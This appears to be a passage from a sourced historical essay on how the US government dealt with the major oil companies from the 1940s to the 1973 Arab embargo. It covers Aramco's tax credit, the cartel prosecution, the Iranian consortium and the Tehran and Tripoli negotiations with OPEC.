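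Ickes and Rodgers later gave a Senate committee different accounts of how the talks ended. Ickes said that the owners had wanted a government partner while the German general Erwin Rommel threatened the Middle East, and had lost interest once the danger passed. This explanation fits the dates poorly, because the last German troops in North Africa surrendered in May 1943, before the corporation existed. Ickes also accused the owners of negotiating in bad faith while they stirred up opposition in Congress. Rodgers said that the two sides had been close to agreement one morning in October, and that Ickes called off the deal that afternoon without warning. Ickes did not deny withdrawing, but said he had been calling Rodgers's bluff.

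Ickes still hoped to buy into Gulf's half of the Kuwait concession. But the corporation's rules required the Secretary of State's approval for any major project, and in January 1944 Hull told him to suspend all such talks. *Memorandum by the Adviser on Political Relations (Murray)* had recommended the suspension because the State Department was about to discuss Middle Eastern oil with Britain and did not want a purchase to interfere. Ickes objected that Ibn Saud had told Chevron he would welcome the American government as a part-owner.

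Ickes's last proposal was a $160 million pipeline from the Saudi fields to the Mediterranean. The government would build it, and the companies would set aside a billion barrels for the armed forces at a 25 per cent discount. The pipeline would have helped two or three companies undercut all the others, which attacked the plan. The council of oil executives that advised Ickes's own wartime agency called the pipeline unnecessary, and the association of smaller American producers called it "fascist". According to American Foreign Relations' essay *Oil: The political economy of foreign oil policy*, any policy that seemed to favour one group of oil companies was sure to be opposed by the rest. Roosevelt let the corporation lapse in 1944. That August his government signed an oil agreement with Britain that would have set up a joint commission, but the industry saw it as a step towards government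 supervision, and the Senate never ratified it.

The government had a good deal to offer or withhold, including aid to the king, steel and money for the refinery. After the talks broke down, Ickes cancelled the refinery, and Hull rebuked him. Hull wrote that the king had already heard about the refinery and was pleased, and would now doubt that the Americans meant to develop his oil. Punishing Aramco would therefore have damaged the American position in Saudi Arabia, which the government had set out to protect.

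The owners later received a great deal of government help without giving the government any shares. The Commerce Department licensed Aramco to export 20,000 tons of scarce steel. In 1947, with the State Department's approval, Exxon and Mobil bought shares in Aramco. Attorney General Tom Clark asked to see the papers but did nothing to stop the sale. The partners then built the Mediterranean pipeline themselves.

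The wartime case for a Saudi reserve had also weakened by then. In April 1948 a Senate committee and Aramco's owners agreed that the Saudi fields would probably be useless to the United States in a war with the Soviet Union, according to the New York Herald Tribune's *Aramco Admits U.S. Might Lose Arab Oil in War* (1948). The committee also accused the owners of overcharging the navy $38 million for Arabian oil, which they denied.

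### The equal split and the US Treasury

TIME's *Foreign Trade Half Half* (1951) describes how Ibn Saud, after two years of asking Aramco for more money, won an equal split of its profits in 1950. His finance minister, Abdullah Suleiman, hired an American tax expert, and in November the king decreed an income tax. Aramco's lawyers argued for two months that the decree broke the 1933 concession, but on 30 December the company accepted the split. In exchange, the minister agreed that the king would not ask for more than half, and that Aramco could pay him in whatever currencies its customers used.

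The king took his extra money as a tax rather than a royalty, which made a large difference to who paid for it. American law treats a royalty as a business expense, which a company subtracts from its income before calculating its US tax. A foreign income tax earns a credit, which the company subtracts from the US tax bill itself. The credit is meant to keep two governments from taxing the same profit.

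Suppose an American company makes $100 million from a foreign oilfield, after production costs but before paying either government. It owes the host state a $20 million royalty, which leaves $80 million of taxable income. The US tax rate is 50 per cent, so the company pays the US Treasury $40 million and keeps $40 million. The host state now demands half of the $100 million, which is $30 million more than the royalty.

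If the company pays the extra $30 million as royalty, its taxable income falls to $50 million and its US tax to $25 million. It keeps $25 million, $15 million less than before. If it pays the $30 million as income tax, it can subtract the whole amount from its original US tax bill of $40 million. It then pays the US Treasury $10 million and still keeps $40 million.

| $ million | Old terms | Extra $30m paid as royalty | Extra $30m paid as income tax |
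|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| US Treasury | 40 | 25 | 10 |
| Company | 40 | 25 | 40 |

The credit cannot exceed the US tax on the foreign income, which is $40 million here. Up to that limit, the company has no financial reason to resist a higher foreign tax, because the US Treasury is paying it.

Aramco's actual figures show the same thing. The Senate Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations, which heard testimony on oil taxation in 1974, published details of the arrangement. According to American Heritage's account of those details, Aramco's US tax fell from $50 million in 1949 to $6 million in 1950, and its payments to the king rose by the same $44 million.

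Aramco's Terry Duce had given the State Department similar figures in confidence within days of the signing (Funkhouser 1951, *Memorandum of Conversation*). In 1950 Aramco had taken in $292 million and spent $66 million. It would pay $6 million in US tax and $110 million to Saudi Arabia, of which $44 million came from the new income taxes. The $44 million is therefore probably the difference the new taxes made to a single year's accounts, not a change from one year to the next. Without those taxes, Aramco would have paid Saudi Arabia $66 million and, on the subcommittee's figure, the US Treasury $50 million, and would still have kept $110 million.

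Other American companies in the Middle East soon made similar deals. Gulf reorganised itself so that its payments to Kuwait would qualify for the credit. Exxon and Mobil had to negotiate at length with their British and French partners in Iraq. *Proposed Treasury Action on Auditing Aramco Tax Statements* (Byroade, 1953) put the total transfer from the US Treasury at about $200 million a year.

### Foreign aid or a tax advantage

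Congress never voted on the arrangement, which some critics later called foreign aid in disguise. American Heritage describes it that way, saying that the National Security Council ordered the arrangement, the State Department got Saudi Arabia to adopt a corporation tax, and Wall Street lawyers drafted the Saudi law to fit the American tax code. This let the government support Ibn Saud discreetly while it supported Israel in public.

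The State Department's records from the time make this account hard to believe, though if it is right, Aramco was an instrument in the full sense. When Duce called on 10 January 1951, Funkhouser's office, which handled Saudi Arabia, did not have a copy of the agreement and did not understand how the two Saudi taxes worked. Duce said Aramco would probably not ask the Treasury for a ruling, but would file its tax return, showing what it had paid the Saudis, and await developments. A company carrying out an order from the president's own council would hardly have needed to wait and see. The scheme was also less well hidden than the magazine suggests, since TIME described the Saudi tax decree within weeks. During the 1950s, according to TIME's *Taxes*, Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming publicly attacked Aramco for paying no US corporate income tax.

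The Treasury did not audit Aramco's 1950 return until early 1953. Byroade, the Assistant Secretary of State for the region, heard that the Treasury's lawyers considered the company within the law, but that its policy staff did not want to take "the full onus" of allowing the transfer and meant to consult leaders of Congress first. He wondered whether the executive branch could settle the matter without turning it over to Congress. He also doubted that a refusal would achieve anything, because the host states would probably make the companies incorporate locally, and the companies might suggest this themselves. The State Department's legal adviser thought it unwise to keep the Treasury from talking to Congress, but he too wanted a prompt decision, reached as quietly as possible.

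Other officials met two days later and concluded that any change could endanger the oil concessions and American investment abroad generally (Funkhouser and Eakens, 1953, *Proposed Treasury Action re Auditing Aramco Tax Statements*). They knew so little about the Treasury's plans that they decided to ask about them first. The Treasury allowed the credit. Officials had therefore probably not designed the transfer, but by 1953 they knew its size, wanted it to continue and preferred not to draw attention to it.

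The companies' defenders saw nothing unusual in the arrangement. In *Implications of Current House of Representatives Action to Amend*, Cookenboo (1974) argued that the Saudi taxes fell on income as the American tax did, and that the Treasury treated them like income taxes in Canada, Britain, France and Australia. This is a fair answer to the charge of special treatment, but it does not address how few other large companies Saudi Arabia had to tax. The British income tax fell on thousands of firms that had no American tax bill to reduce, and the British government had to answer to them. The Saudi tax of 27 December 1950 applied only to petroleum companies, and Aramco had agreed to it on the understanding that the US Treasury would bear the cost.

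By the 1970s the sums were far larger. *Federal Income Tax Treatment of United States Oil Corporations* (Ross, 1974) uses a figure of $5.1 billion for the foreign taxes American oil companies paid. Ross, a former Treasury lawyer, based the paper on testimony to the Senate subcommittee.

Aramco certainly valued the tax credit. Duce said that the Saudi laws "virtually eliminated all U.S. taxes", and the new agreement cut the royalty from about 32 cents a barrel to 21, so more of the king's half came as tax. But on the 1950 figures, the company kept no more profit than before. It gained a satisfied host government at no cost to itself. This was worth a great deal, because Anglo-Iranian was refusing Iran similar terms at the time and lost its concession within months.

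### The cartel case and the Iranian consortium

While one part of the government tolerated the companies' tax credit, another prepared to prosecute them. After the Federal Trade Commission's report on the majors' agreements, President Truman told the Department of Justice in June 1952 to put the case before a grand jury, a panel that decides whether to bring criminal charges. The department made its own national security argument, that the cartel discouraged drilling in the United States and submitted uniform bids to supply oil to the armed forces. It was also suing to recover about $70 million that three of the companies had allegedly overcharged the US programme of aid to Europe.

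Nationalisation had meanwhile taken Iran's oil off the market, and the State Department needed someone to sell it. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1952) records that Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, told a meeting on 8 October that Iran's government needed money quickly, and that only Anglo-Iranian and the other majors had enough tankers to move large quantities of Iranian oil. Acheson hoped that some smaller American companies might buy the oil and resell most of it to Anglo-Iranian. The Attorney General, James McGranery, replied that this would be "a cartel with the blessings of the Government". He objected even more to using the majors, because he would be asking men he had accused of a crime to help with national security.

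General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought losing Iran might leave three months instead of six to get forces into position to defend the Suez Canal. He said he did not care how much the Department of Justice took from the companies in fines, as long as the country did not lose the oil. McGranery's colleague Leonard Emmerglick answered that the military argument favoured prosecution, because the companies' agreements held down production and raised prices. He also warned that the immunities the government had already granted, during the war and the Abadan shutdown, were embarrassing him in the case, and that the companies would cite any new one in their defence.

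In January 1953 the State and Defense Departments recommended that the government end the grand jury investigation and consider a civil suit instead. They argued that a criminal trial would encourage nationalisation in Venezuela and the Middle East. There was little evidence for this. In *Additional Material on Foreign Reaction to U.S. Actions in Regard to Oil*, Evans conceded to a colleague that the paper was "not very specific" about the harm, and that no one could be certain what a trial would do. But he thought nationalist feeling was so strong that the government should take no unnecessary risks. The Department of Justice objected that a civil case would take four to six years, compared with twelve to fifteen months for a criminal one.

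Truman sided with State and Defense a week before he left office. In his *Letter to the Attorney General on the Grand Jury Investigation* (Truman, 1953), he asked for a civil suit if the companies would agree to hand over the documents the grand jury had demanded. The Eisenhower administration filed one in April. In *Civil Anti-trust Oil Case*, Phleger (1953) reported that the Attorney General had removed six companies, including Aramco, Anglo-Iranian and Shell, from the list of defendants at the State Department's request, which left only the five American majors.

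After the coup in Iran that August, the government asked the same five companies to help run Iran's oil industry. Herbert Hoover Jr., an oil consultant and the son of the former president, negotiated for the State Department. He set two conditions, which The Mossadegh Project's *Divvying Up the Loot* quotes from the official record. The big companies had to make room in the market for Iranian oil, and the Department of Justice had to agree not to press the cartel suit. When the National Security Council later discussed Iran policy, the new Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, told it that approval would mean a policy contrary to the antitrust laws. According to State Department minutes, the department's two most senior men agreed that this was "substantially if not literally correct".

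The companies said they were reluctant to join the Iranian consortium. In December 1953 Orville Harden of Exxon wrote to the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that his company had no particular commercial interest in joining, but would make an effort because national security was at stake. The claim about commercial interest was at least partly true. The majors had replaced the lost Iranian oil by pumping more elsewhere, and to make room for it again they would have to hold down output in countries like Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, whose rulers would want to know why. The government had also made the security argument many times. The National Security Council had described the loss of Iran as a threat to the whole Middle East, Pakistan and India.

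But it also suited the companies to sound reluctant, since they wanted protection from prosecution and could ask the government for more if they were doing it a favour than if they were pursuing a bargain. The oil was also attractive. American Heritage puts its production cost at about ten cents a barrel, and if the majors had stayed out, somebody else might eventually have sold it at a discount.

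Dulles's State Department told Exxon that it did not object to the companies meeting Anglo-Iranian in London, on the understanding that Hoover would attend (Phleger, *AIOC Invites U.S. Firms to London*). The British proposed that the heads of the American companies negotiate shares and management with Anglo-Iranian before anyone went to Tehran (State Department, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Iran*, 1954). The companies thus settled much of the deal among themselves. In the final agreement, Anglo-Iranian took 40 per cent, Shell 14 per cent and Compagnie Française des Pétroles 6 per cent. Exxon, Mobil, Chevron, Texaco and Gulf took 8 per cent each. In 1955 each of these five gave up one percentage point to a group of smaller American companies.

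The Attorney General gave the National Security Council an opinion on the plan, and the parties adjusted the terms to fit it. Under one of these adjustments, described in an April 1954 telegram from the State Department (1954), the smaller companies could appoint a single agent to represent them in the consortium, but each had to be free to sell its own oil once the oil had left Iran. The government thus approved joint production but still objected to joint selling.

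The cartel suit narrowed in the same way. Kaufman's *Oil cartel case* traces how a criminal case against joint production became civil suits about marketing and pricing. Those suits ended in consent decrees, which are court orders that the parties agree to without a trial. The joint companies that owned the oilfields survived, although the Department of Justice later asked the National Security Council how breaking them up would affect national security, as Hager recorded in *Request for views on foreign relations implications of divestiture*. Kaufman concludes that ideas of national security had destroyed most of the case's value.

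### Containment and business power

On one reading, the companies in these years served the policy of containment, which aimed to stop the Soviet Union from gaining ground. They paid the Saudi king enough to keep him friendly and supplied Western Europe with oil. Iran is the best evidence for this reading. The companies went in when the government asked them to and offered antitrust protection in return. They acted as instruments of policy there, even if they also expected to make money.

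In *Oil and the American century*, the historian David Painter puts more weight on business power. He describes a partnership in which private companies took the initiative and the government supported them abroad, after earlier attempts at a foreign oil policy had failed because of disagreements about how far the state should be involved. The plans that failed support this view. Public ownership, the public pipeline and the agreement with Britain would each have given the government some direct say over Middle Eastern oil, and the industry helped to defeat all three. The tax credit and the consortium, which left the companies in control, both went through.

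The industry was divided, however. Smaller producers fought the pipeline because it would have helped Chevron and Texaco. Bradley was happy for the companies to pay any fine, so it is hard to see him as their spokesman. He and Acheson opposed the prosecution because they wanted the oil to flow and could not see who else would move it. That dependence is still a kind of business power, and it may be more durable than lobbying because it sways even officials who feel no particular sympathy for the companies. Each time the government relied on the majors to solve a problem, it also made them harder to replace. In 1971, when the companies wanted to bargain jointly with the oil-exporting countries, they went back to the Department of Justice for antitrust clearance.

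## Joint bargaining with OPEC at Tehran and Tripoli, 1970 to 1971

In 1970 Libya won concessions from oil companies by taking them on one at a time. In response, twenty-three companies joined forces in January 1971 and told the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which host states had founded in 1960, that they would negotiate only with all its members together. The US Department of Justice let the companies act jointly, though it had once tried to prosecute the biggest of them as a cartel. The companies began to back down from their demand within about a week.

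### Libya and Occidental

By 1969 Libya supplied a quarter of Western Europe's oil. Its crude was low in sulphur and could reach Europe without passing through the Suez Canal, which had been closed since the 1967 war. In May 1970 a break in the pipeline from Saudi Arabia to the Mediterranean made oil close to Europe even scarcer. Much of Libya's output belonged to companies smaller than the majors. *Public Interest, Private Profits* (Petrini 2014) puts their share at nearly 70 per cent, while *Libyan Ultimatum*, a chapter of Sampson's book on the majors, puts it at half.

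In September 1969 Muammar Gaddafi and other young officers overthrew the Libyan king. They asked the companies to raise the posted price by 40 cents a barrel, but Exxon would not offer more than five. James Akins, the State Department's oil expert, told several of the majors that he thought the Libyan demand was fair, but they ignored him.

Exxon had oil in many other countries, so the Libyans put pressure on Occidental, a California company run by Armand Hammer. Occidental had European refineries to supply and no other source of crude for them. In May and June 1970 the Libyans ordered it to cut its output from 680,000 barrels a day to 500,000. They said this was to conserve the field, and many oilmen did think that Occidental was pumping too fast.

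In July Hammer asked Kenneth Jamieson, the head of Exxon, for replacement oil at close to cost. Jamieson offered it at the normal price for outsiders, which Hammer could not afford. Exxon disliked Occidental, whose oil was flooding its European markets. Sampson thinks Jamieson was slow to see that both companies were in danger.

The refusal looks expensive in hindsight. Shell calculated that the majors earned about 33 cents a barrel in the Eastern Hemisphere in 1970. Giving up that much on 180,000 barrels a day would have cost Exxon about $60,000 a day. The 30-cent increase that Libya eventually won, taxed at 50 per cent or more, cost Exxon at least $110,000 a day on its own Libyan output. The comparison is rough, because Libya could have cut Occidental's output further, and Exxon could pass the higher tax on to its customers.

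On 4 September Hammer accepted an immediate increase of 30 cents, a further two cents a year for five years, and a tax rate of 58 per cent instead of 50. Three other small companies soon agreed to similar terms. Shell, their partner in the same fields, refused, and Libya stopped Shell's output of 150,000 barrels a day.

The heads of Shell and BP, Sir David Barran and Sir Eric Drake, wanted to hold out even if they lost their Libyan concessions. They told the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Alec Douglas-Home, that without Libyan oil the companies could still meet 85 to 90 per cent of Europe's needs for at least six months. Douglas-Home sounded out other European ministers, who were unwilling to take the risk.

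On 25 September the two chairmen and the heads of the American majors met State Department officials in Washington. The department feared that if Libya cut off its oil, European governments would make their own deals with Libya. If the majors then refused to refine that oil, the governments might take over the refineries. Barran suggested daring the Libyans to nationalise, but Chevron and Texaco, usually the hardest bargainers, now wanted to settle, and both had signed by 30 September. Exxon, Mobil and BP followed, and Shell gave in on 16 October.

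Libya had also claimed back payments because it thought the posted price had been too low since 1965. The companies agreed to pay higher tax rates, between 54 and 58 per cent, instead of a lump sum. This spread the cost over several years, and they could deduct the tax from their tax bills at home. But other host states saw only that Libya was getting more than half. By the end of the year the Gulf states had won 55 per cent, and Venezuela had set its rate at 60. In December OPEC made 55 per cent its minimum and called for higher posted prices in every member country.

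Libya then asked for another 50 cents a barrel, and 25 cents more for reinvestment. Henry Schuler, who represented the Texan company Bunker Hunt in Libya, later described the Libyans' reasoning to a Senate subcommittee. They argued that if everyone now received 55 per cent, they had won nothing special in September, and the companies owed them the same advantage again. Oilmen called this leapfrogging, and it could go on indefinitely as long as each country negotiated separately.

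### The companies' common front

At New Year, Barran wrote to the other companies in Libya proposing that they negotiate with the host states only as a group. On 11 January they met in the New York office of John McCloy, a lawyer who advised all seven majors and most of the larger independents. Akins and an official from the Justice Department's antitrust division waited in the anteroom to read the drafts and refer them to Washington.

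The meeting produced a joint message to OPEC. The companies offered higher posted prices and some protection against inflation for five years, but only if they could settle with all the members at once. They ruled out back payments, compulsory reinvestment and tax rates above 55 per cent. Besides the majors, the signatories included CFP, Japan's Arabian Oil Company and firms from Belgium and Germany, and another eleven companies joined later. The Italian state company ENI, which nobody had invited, stayed out, and so did the French state group that became Elf.

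Fifteen companies also signed a secret three-year agreement to protect one another in Libya. None would settle with the government without the others' consent, and if Libya ordered one to cut its output, the rest would share the loss in fixed proportions. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the agreement explains that companies with oil in the Persian Gulf would also supply some of it to the smaller firms. If Libya stopped 200,000 barrels a day of Bunker Hunt's oil, for example, the other producers would hand over some of their own, the majors would add oil from the Gulf, and Bunker Hunt could go on supplying most of its customers. Libya would lose the tax on 200,000 barrels a day without forcing anyone to settle. Hammer had asked Exxon for much the same protection six months earlier.

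The companies got antitrust clearance for all this through business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a company's proposed plan. The letters let the companies pool production, discuss prices and negotiate jointly in a particular crisis, provided that they reported to the department through McCloy. He was therefore monitoring his own clients for the government. He maintained that the first letter was not a waiver of the law and called it "pretty left-handed". When the companies began to retreat, Richard McLaren, the head of the antitrust division, warned McCloy that the clearance covered only the original plan for a single negotiation with all of OPEC.

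In 1973 a campaign group sued to obtain the letters and the sharing agreement. Warren Clark, a State Department official, warned a colleague that senators would "fry the State Department" if it had classified the papers to protect a cartel. The department still advised keeping most of them secret, arguing that publication could harm national security.

The chief executives set strategy from New York, and a committee called the London Policy Group managed the negotiations from day to day. Kuiken lists its members as the seven majors, CFP, Marathon, Continental, Bunker Hunt, Occidental, Amerada-Hess, Atlantic Richfield, Grace Petroleum and Germany's Gelsenberg. They met in the basement of BP's headquarters without diplomats. BP and Shell, which had less to fear from antitrust law, dominated the meetings and were very well informed. When the Americans worried that OPEC was about to raise the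 issue of currencies, Shell told them that its people had been watching OPEC's Vienna office and had seen no monetary experts go in.

The group's chief negotiators were George Piercy of Exxon and Lord Strathalmond of BP, whose father, Sir William Fraser, was BP's chairman during the Abadan crisis.

### Irwin's mission

On 15 January, McCloy and several company heads asked the Secretary of State, William Rogers, to persuade the Gulf rulers to moderate their demands. President Nixon sent John Irwin, a lawyer who had just become Under Secretary of State, and Irwin left the next day.

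*Telegram From the Under Secretary of State (Irwin)* (1971) describes Irwin's meeting with the Shah. Irwin told him that the United States was not representing the companies but wanted a stable agreement. The Shah thought the companies' offer was a good basis for talks but would not accept a single negotiation that included Libya and Venezuela. He said that Iran could not impose terms on those countries and that it would be a dirty trick to hold up a Gulf settlement until they signed. He promised that the Gulf states would keep to a five-year agreement even if Libya later got more. The rulers of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait gave Irwin similar assurances.

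Irwin thought this dealt with the danger of leapfrogging. On 19 January he advised Washington to urge the companies to negotiate with the Gulf separately, unless they had good reasons against it that he did not know about. The next day he wrote that he had been careful not to take sides on this with the three rulers. He had by then gathered that the companies' objection concerned their agreement among themselves, but admitted that he did not know how serious a problem this was. The US government had cleared a joint strategy before sending Irwin, who only partly understood it.

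Douglas MacArthur, the American ambassador in Tehran, also recommended separate talks. By the time Piercy and Strathalmond began work there, the Iranian finance minister, Jamshid Amouzegar, believed that he and the Shah had won the Americans over. The two negotiators cabled home that this made their position very difficult.

The London Policy Group gave way almost at once. On 20 January it decided it could accept "separate (but necessarily connected)" discussions. Piercy would negotiate in Tripoli and Strathalmond in Tehran. The companies hoped to connect the two sets of talks through the Saudi and Iraqi oil that reached the Mediterranean by pipeline. If the Gulf talks also fixed a price for this oil, Libya would find it harder to ask for much more. But the Gulf states would not discuss Mediterranean prices, so in practice the talks were separate.

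Akins went to London to explain Irwin's findings. The State Department's record of his meetings shows that most of the majors accepted his view that a reasonable Gulf settlement would make Libya easier to deal with. The smaller companies did not accept it, and told him that they had joined the common front "to save their skins" and expected the majors to sacrifice them in Libya to protect the much larger fields in the Gulf.

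### The terms

When formal talks began in Tehran on 28 January, Strathalmond offered to raise posted prices by 15 cents a barrel, and Amouzegar asked for 54. The London Policy Group discussed asking governments for help but decided to rely on OPEC's assurances. Schuler protested by telephone to the chief executives in New York. His colleague Norman Rooney told the majors' representatives at dinner that they were betraying the small companies. The small companies did not use their power to veto the retreat.

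The companies had little contact with governments, but what they had still caused them embarrassment. The London Policy Group sent its proposed terms to Tehran through the Foreign Office, so the cable carried Douglas-Home's name. A public relations man left a copy on a table, and newspapers printed it the next morning. This allowed Amouzegar to suggest that the British government was running the negotiations.

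In early February OPEC announced that its members would impose their terms by law if the companies did not accept them by the 15th, and would cut off any company that still refused. The companies signed on 14 February. Time's *Oil Power to the Producers* lists the main terms as an immediate rise of 35 cents, a tax rate of 55 per cent, and yearly increases until 1975 of five cents plus 2.5 per cent for inflation. Sampson puts the first rise at 30 cents, and Petrini at almost 49 cents for Iranian light crude. The figures probably differ because the agreement also adjusted prices for quality and abolished some discounts.

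In Tripoli the Libyans ignored Piercy and summoned the companies one by one. Major Abdul Salaam Jalloud threw the offers from Chevron and Texaco on the floor, and their representatives picked them up. Eventually he agreed to bargain with two men who represented all the companies, Enno Schubert of Gelsenberg and Andrew Ensor of Mobil. After hours of haggling they were two cents apart. Ensor offered $3.29, but Jalloud held out for $3.30 because $3.29 sounded so much lower. He got $3.30, with premiums that brought the price to $3.45, and fifteen companies signed on 2 April.

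| Settlement | Posted price before | Posted price after |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, autumn 1970 | about $2.24 | about $2.54 |
| Tehran, February 1971 (Saudi light crude) | $1.80 | $2.18 |
| Tripoli, April 1971 | about $2.54 | $3.45 with premiums |

The Libyan prices are approximate and derived from the increases that Sampson reports. Some of the price gap between Libyan and Gulf oil reflected the Libyan oil's quality and shorter voyage to Europe, but the Shah thought the gap was too wide. MacArthur (1971), in *Telegram From the Embassy in Iran to the Department of State*, reported the Shah's complaint that the companies always gave more to radical governments than to friendly ones. The Shah said that he would keep his five-year promise but would look for money outside the agreement. In July, Iran obtained a new port fee worth $12 million to $15 million a year and a payment of $2.4 million for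 revenue it had lost on a barter deal, according to the U.S. Embassy in Tehran's *Consortium Agreement With Iran*. These gains restarted the leapfrogging without technically breaking the Tehran agreement.

### Why the front broke

Some company representatives blamed Washington. They had asked for an envoy to support them, but he came back recommending what the Shah wanted. The State Department had also opposed a confrontation with Libya in September, when Shell and BP were ready for one. Peter Flanigan, Nixon's assistant for international economic affairs, even saw an advantage in giving way. He wrote that month that higher oil prices would make American industry more competitive, because they would hurt Europe and Japan far more than the United States. Irwin's telegrams show no sign of this reasoning and focus on the harm that a shutdown would do to America's allies.

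Irwin's mission probably hastened the retreat, but the companies themselves then chose not to ask governments for more help, and the small firms did not use their veto. Antitrust law may have hurt the companies more than his mission did. Irwin told the Shah that they had been unable to prepare a joint position until the Justice Department gave its assurances on 15 January. Petrini dates the clearance to 13 January, but on either date the negotiators had less than a week before they faced Amouzegar.

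The companies were divided before the mission. Exxon had refused to help Hammer in July 1970, and Chevron and Texaco had broken with the other majors in September. Some of their colleagues suspected that these two did not mind a higher price that would hurt the small companies. Petrini adds that by 1971 none of the majors had a strong reason to fight for cheap oil, because they could charge their customers more. Barran had said in 1968 that Shell could live with pressure from host states if it remained free to raise its own prices.

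The figures support this view. A Kuwaiti minister told Irwin's party that the companies could pay the Gulf states' increase out of their profits. *OPEC Oil* (1971), an American intelligence note, estimated that the agreement immediately raised the Gulf governments' revenue by almost 30 per cent. If the governments had been collecting about 86 cents a barrel, Shell's average for the Eastern Hemisphere in 1970, their revenue rose by roughly 26 cents a barrel. That would have taken most of the companies' 33-cent profit a barrel, so they had a strong reason to pass the increase on.

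The third explanation is that oil had become too scarce for the companies to resist. The majors replaced Iran's oil in 1951, but by late 1970 there was little to spare. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Libya to the Department of State* (1970) noted that Europe had lost a million barrels a day of nearby crude through the Libyan cuts and the broken pipeline, and that almost every tanker was in use. The Senate subcommittee's *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East* adds that the United States had no spare capacity it could bring into production quickly. The Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, reminded Piercy at Tehran that the companies could not withstand a shutdown.

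This is the best explanation for what happened at Tehran. Western Europe got about 40 per cent of its oil from Gulf terminals and Japan almost 90 per cent, and nobody could have replaced that much, however united the companies were. The explanation works less well for Libya in 1970. If Barran and Drake were right about supplies, Europe could have managed for six months without Libyan oil. Schuler thought the Libyans were bluffing. The embassy also listed the number and variety of companies in Libya as one cause of the companies' defeat. A sharing agreement in July 1970 might not have kept prices down for long, but it would have denied Libya the easy victory that encouraged other producers.

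On 14 February, the day the companies signed at Tehran, Drake had lunch with the prime minister, Edward Heath, at Chequers. According to Kuiken, he told Heath that oil supplies and prices were now "a political problem for Governments, not a commercial problem for companies". He said that Europe was at the mercy of the producing states and that the companies could not see what more they could do. Drake had an interest in saying this, because his company had just accepted expensive terms. But the American embassy in Tripoli, which had no such interest, had warned in December that control over the supply and price of oil was passing to the host states.

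Drake did not want governments to take over the companies' business. In a July paper, BP expressed concern that critics of the two agreements wanted governments to buy oil directly from the producing states, which would leave the companies with little to do. BP and Shell preferred that the consuming countries form a bloc to bargain with OPEC. British officials studied the idea and judged it too difficult or too dangerous. Heath still had no workable plan when the embargo began in October 1973.

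## The embargo of 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Ten days later the Gulf states raised the posted price of oil by 70 per cent, to $5.11 a barrel, without asking the companies. The Arab producers then began cutting their output by at least 5 per cent a month, and on 20 October they stopped all sales to the United States and the Netherlands, which had helped Israel (Kuiken 2013, in *Empires of Energy*). They relied on the majors to carry this out, so four American companies spent the winter enforcing an embargo against their own country. During the same winter, Edward Heath tried to make BP and Shell put Britain first.

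### Faisal's warnings

The companies had warning before the embargo. On 23 May 1973, in Geneva, King Faisal of Saudi Arabia told Aramco officials that he would nationalise the company if the United States did not change its policy towards Israel. JTA's *Testimony Shows Aramco Officials Carried out Faisal's Order* (1974), a news agency's summary of evidence given to the Senate Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations, reports that they took the warning to officials in Washington, and that Aramco's four owners (Exxon, Mobil, Chevron and Texaco) spent the next few months lobbying. On 26 July Otto Miller, the chairman of Chevron, wrote to his shareholders and employees urging them to support "the aspirations of the Arab people". No major had publicly taken the Arab side before, and heavy criticism led to a retraction. The companies reported to the king on their efforts.

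On 12 October, while Washington was deciding whether to resupply Israel, the companies wrote to warn President Nixon that more military aid would have a "critical and adverse" effect on relations with the moderate Arab producers. Nixon apparently did not answer. American transport planes landed in Israel on 14 October, and on 19 October Nixon proposed $2.2 billion in military aid. Saudi Arabia, which had at first rejected a total embargo, imposed one the next day.

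An investigator for the subcommittee told the senators that Aramco had acted as "an instrument of the Saudi Arabian government". There is a good case for this, since the king made a demand and backed it with a threat, and the companies did what he asked and told him so. Frank Jungers, Aramco's president, later recalled the same pressure in an interview with PBS Frontline, *Frank Jungers*. But the companies also had their own reasons to want Washington on better terms with the Arabs, since they could lose their largest oilfields in a quarrel.

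The lobbying probably made little difference, because the government already knew what the companies were telling it. The U.S. Defense Department's official history, *Rising Interests in the Persian Gulf*, shows that as early as 1970 American intelligence had called some interruption of oil "almost certain" if there was a new war. In April 1973 James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, told Nixon that the Saudis were talking about a cutoff. On 10 October, as Secretary of Defense, he told Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, that supporting Israel might mean losing Saudi Arabia. Nixon's government therefore knew the risk when it sent the arms. American policy did become friendlier to the Arabs afterwards, but Jerome Levinson, the subcommittee's chief counsel, found no evidence that the companies had caused this.

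### Enforcing the embargo

On 21 October the Saudi government formally instructed Aramco to stop shipping oil to the countries on its list. It threatened the companies with nationalisation if they did not cooperate, and soon extended the ban to fuel for American forces anywhere in the world.

Aramco could easily stop loading tankers for New York, but a cargo bound for Italy could change course at sea, or be refined there and shipped to New York as petrol. The Saudis therefore made Aramco certify that each barrel had gone to its intended destination. According to Jungers's memoirs, quoted in Marine Link's *A History of U.S. Oil Export Controls* (2014), the company set up a small group of staff to "designate, document and verify every shipment".

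Robert Stobaugh, a Harvard professor who analysed the embargo, told the Senate subcommittee that the Saudis could enforce it more easily because they had only four companies to deal with. If a hundred companies had been buying the oil and shipping it in independently owned tankers, the Saudi government would have found the ban much harder to enforce. In *The Reckoning*, a chapter of his book on the majors, Sampson reports that American imports of Arab oil had fallen from 1.2 million barrels a day to 18,000 by February 1974.

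Aramco also had to produce less, on the king's order. Saudi Arabia cut output by 10 per cent and then subtracted the oil that would have gone to the United States. By the end of October, about a fifth of its production had stopped. W. W. Messick of Chevron, who was also Aramco's top technical officer, testified that the embargo had taken the company "off the hook", because technical problems and late deliveries of equipment would have forced it to cut production anyway.

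The American government had few ways to respond. On 26 October Kenneth Jamieson, the chairman of Exxon, warned Kissinger that the American economy might break down. By then Exxon's own affiliate had been enforcing the embargo for five days. Schlesinger was attracted to the idea of using marines to seize Abu Dhabi. But the permanent American force in the Gulf consisted of a command ship and two destroyers, and in January the Joint Chiefs of Staff still had no firm plan.

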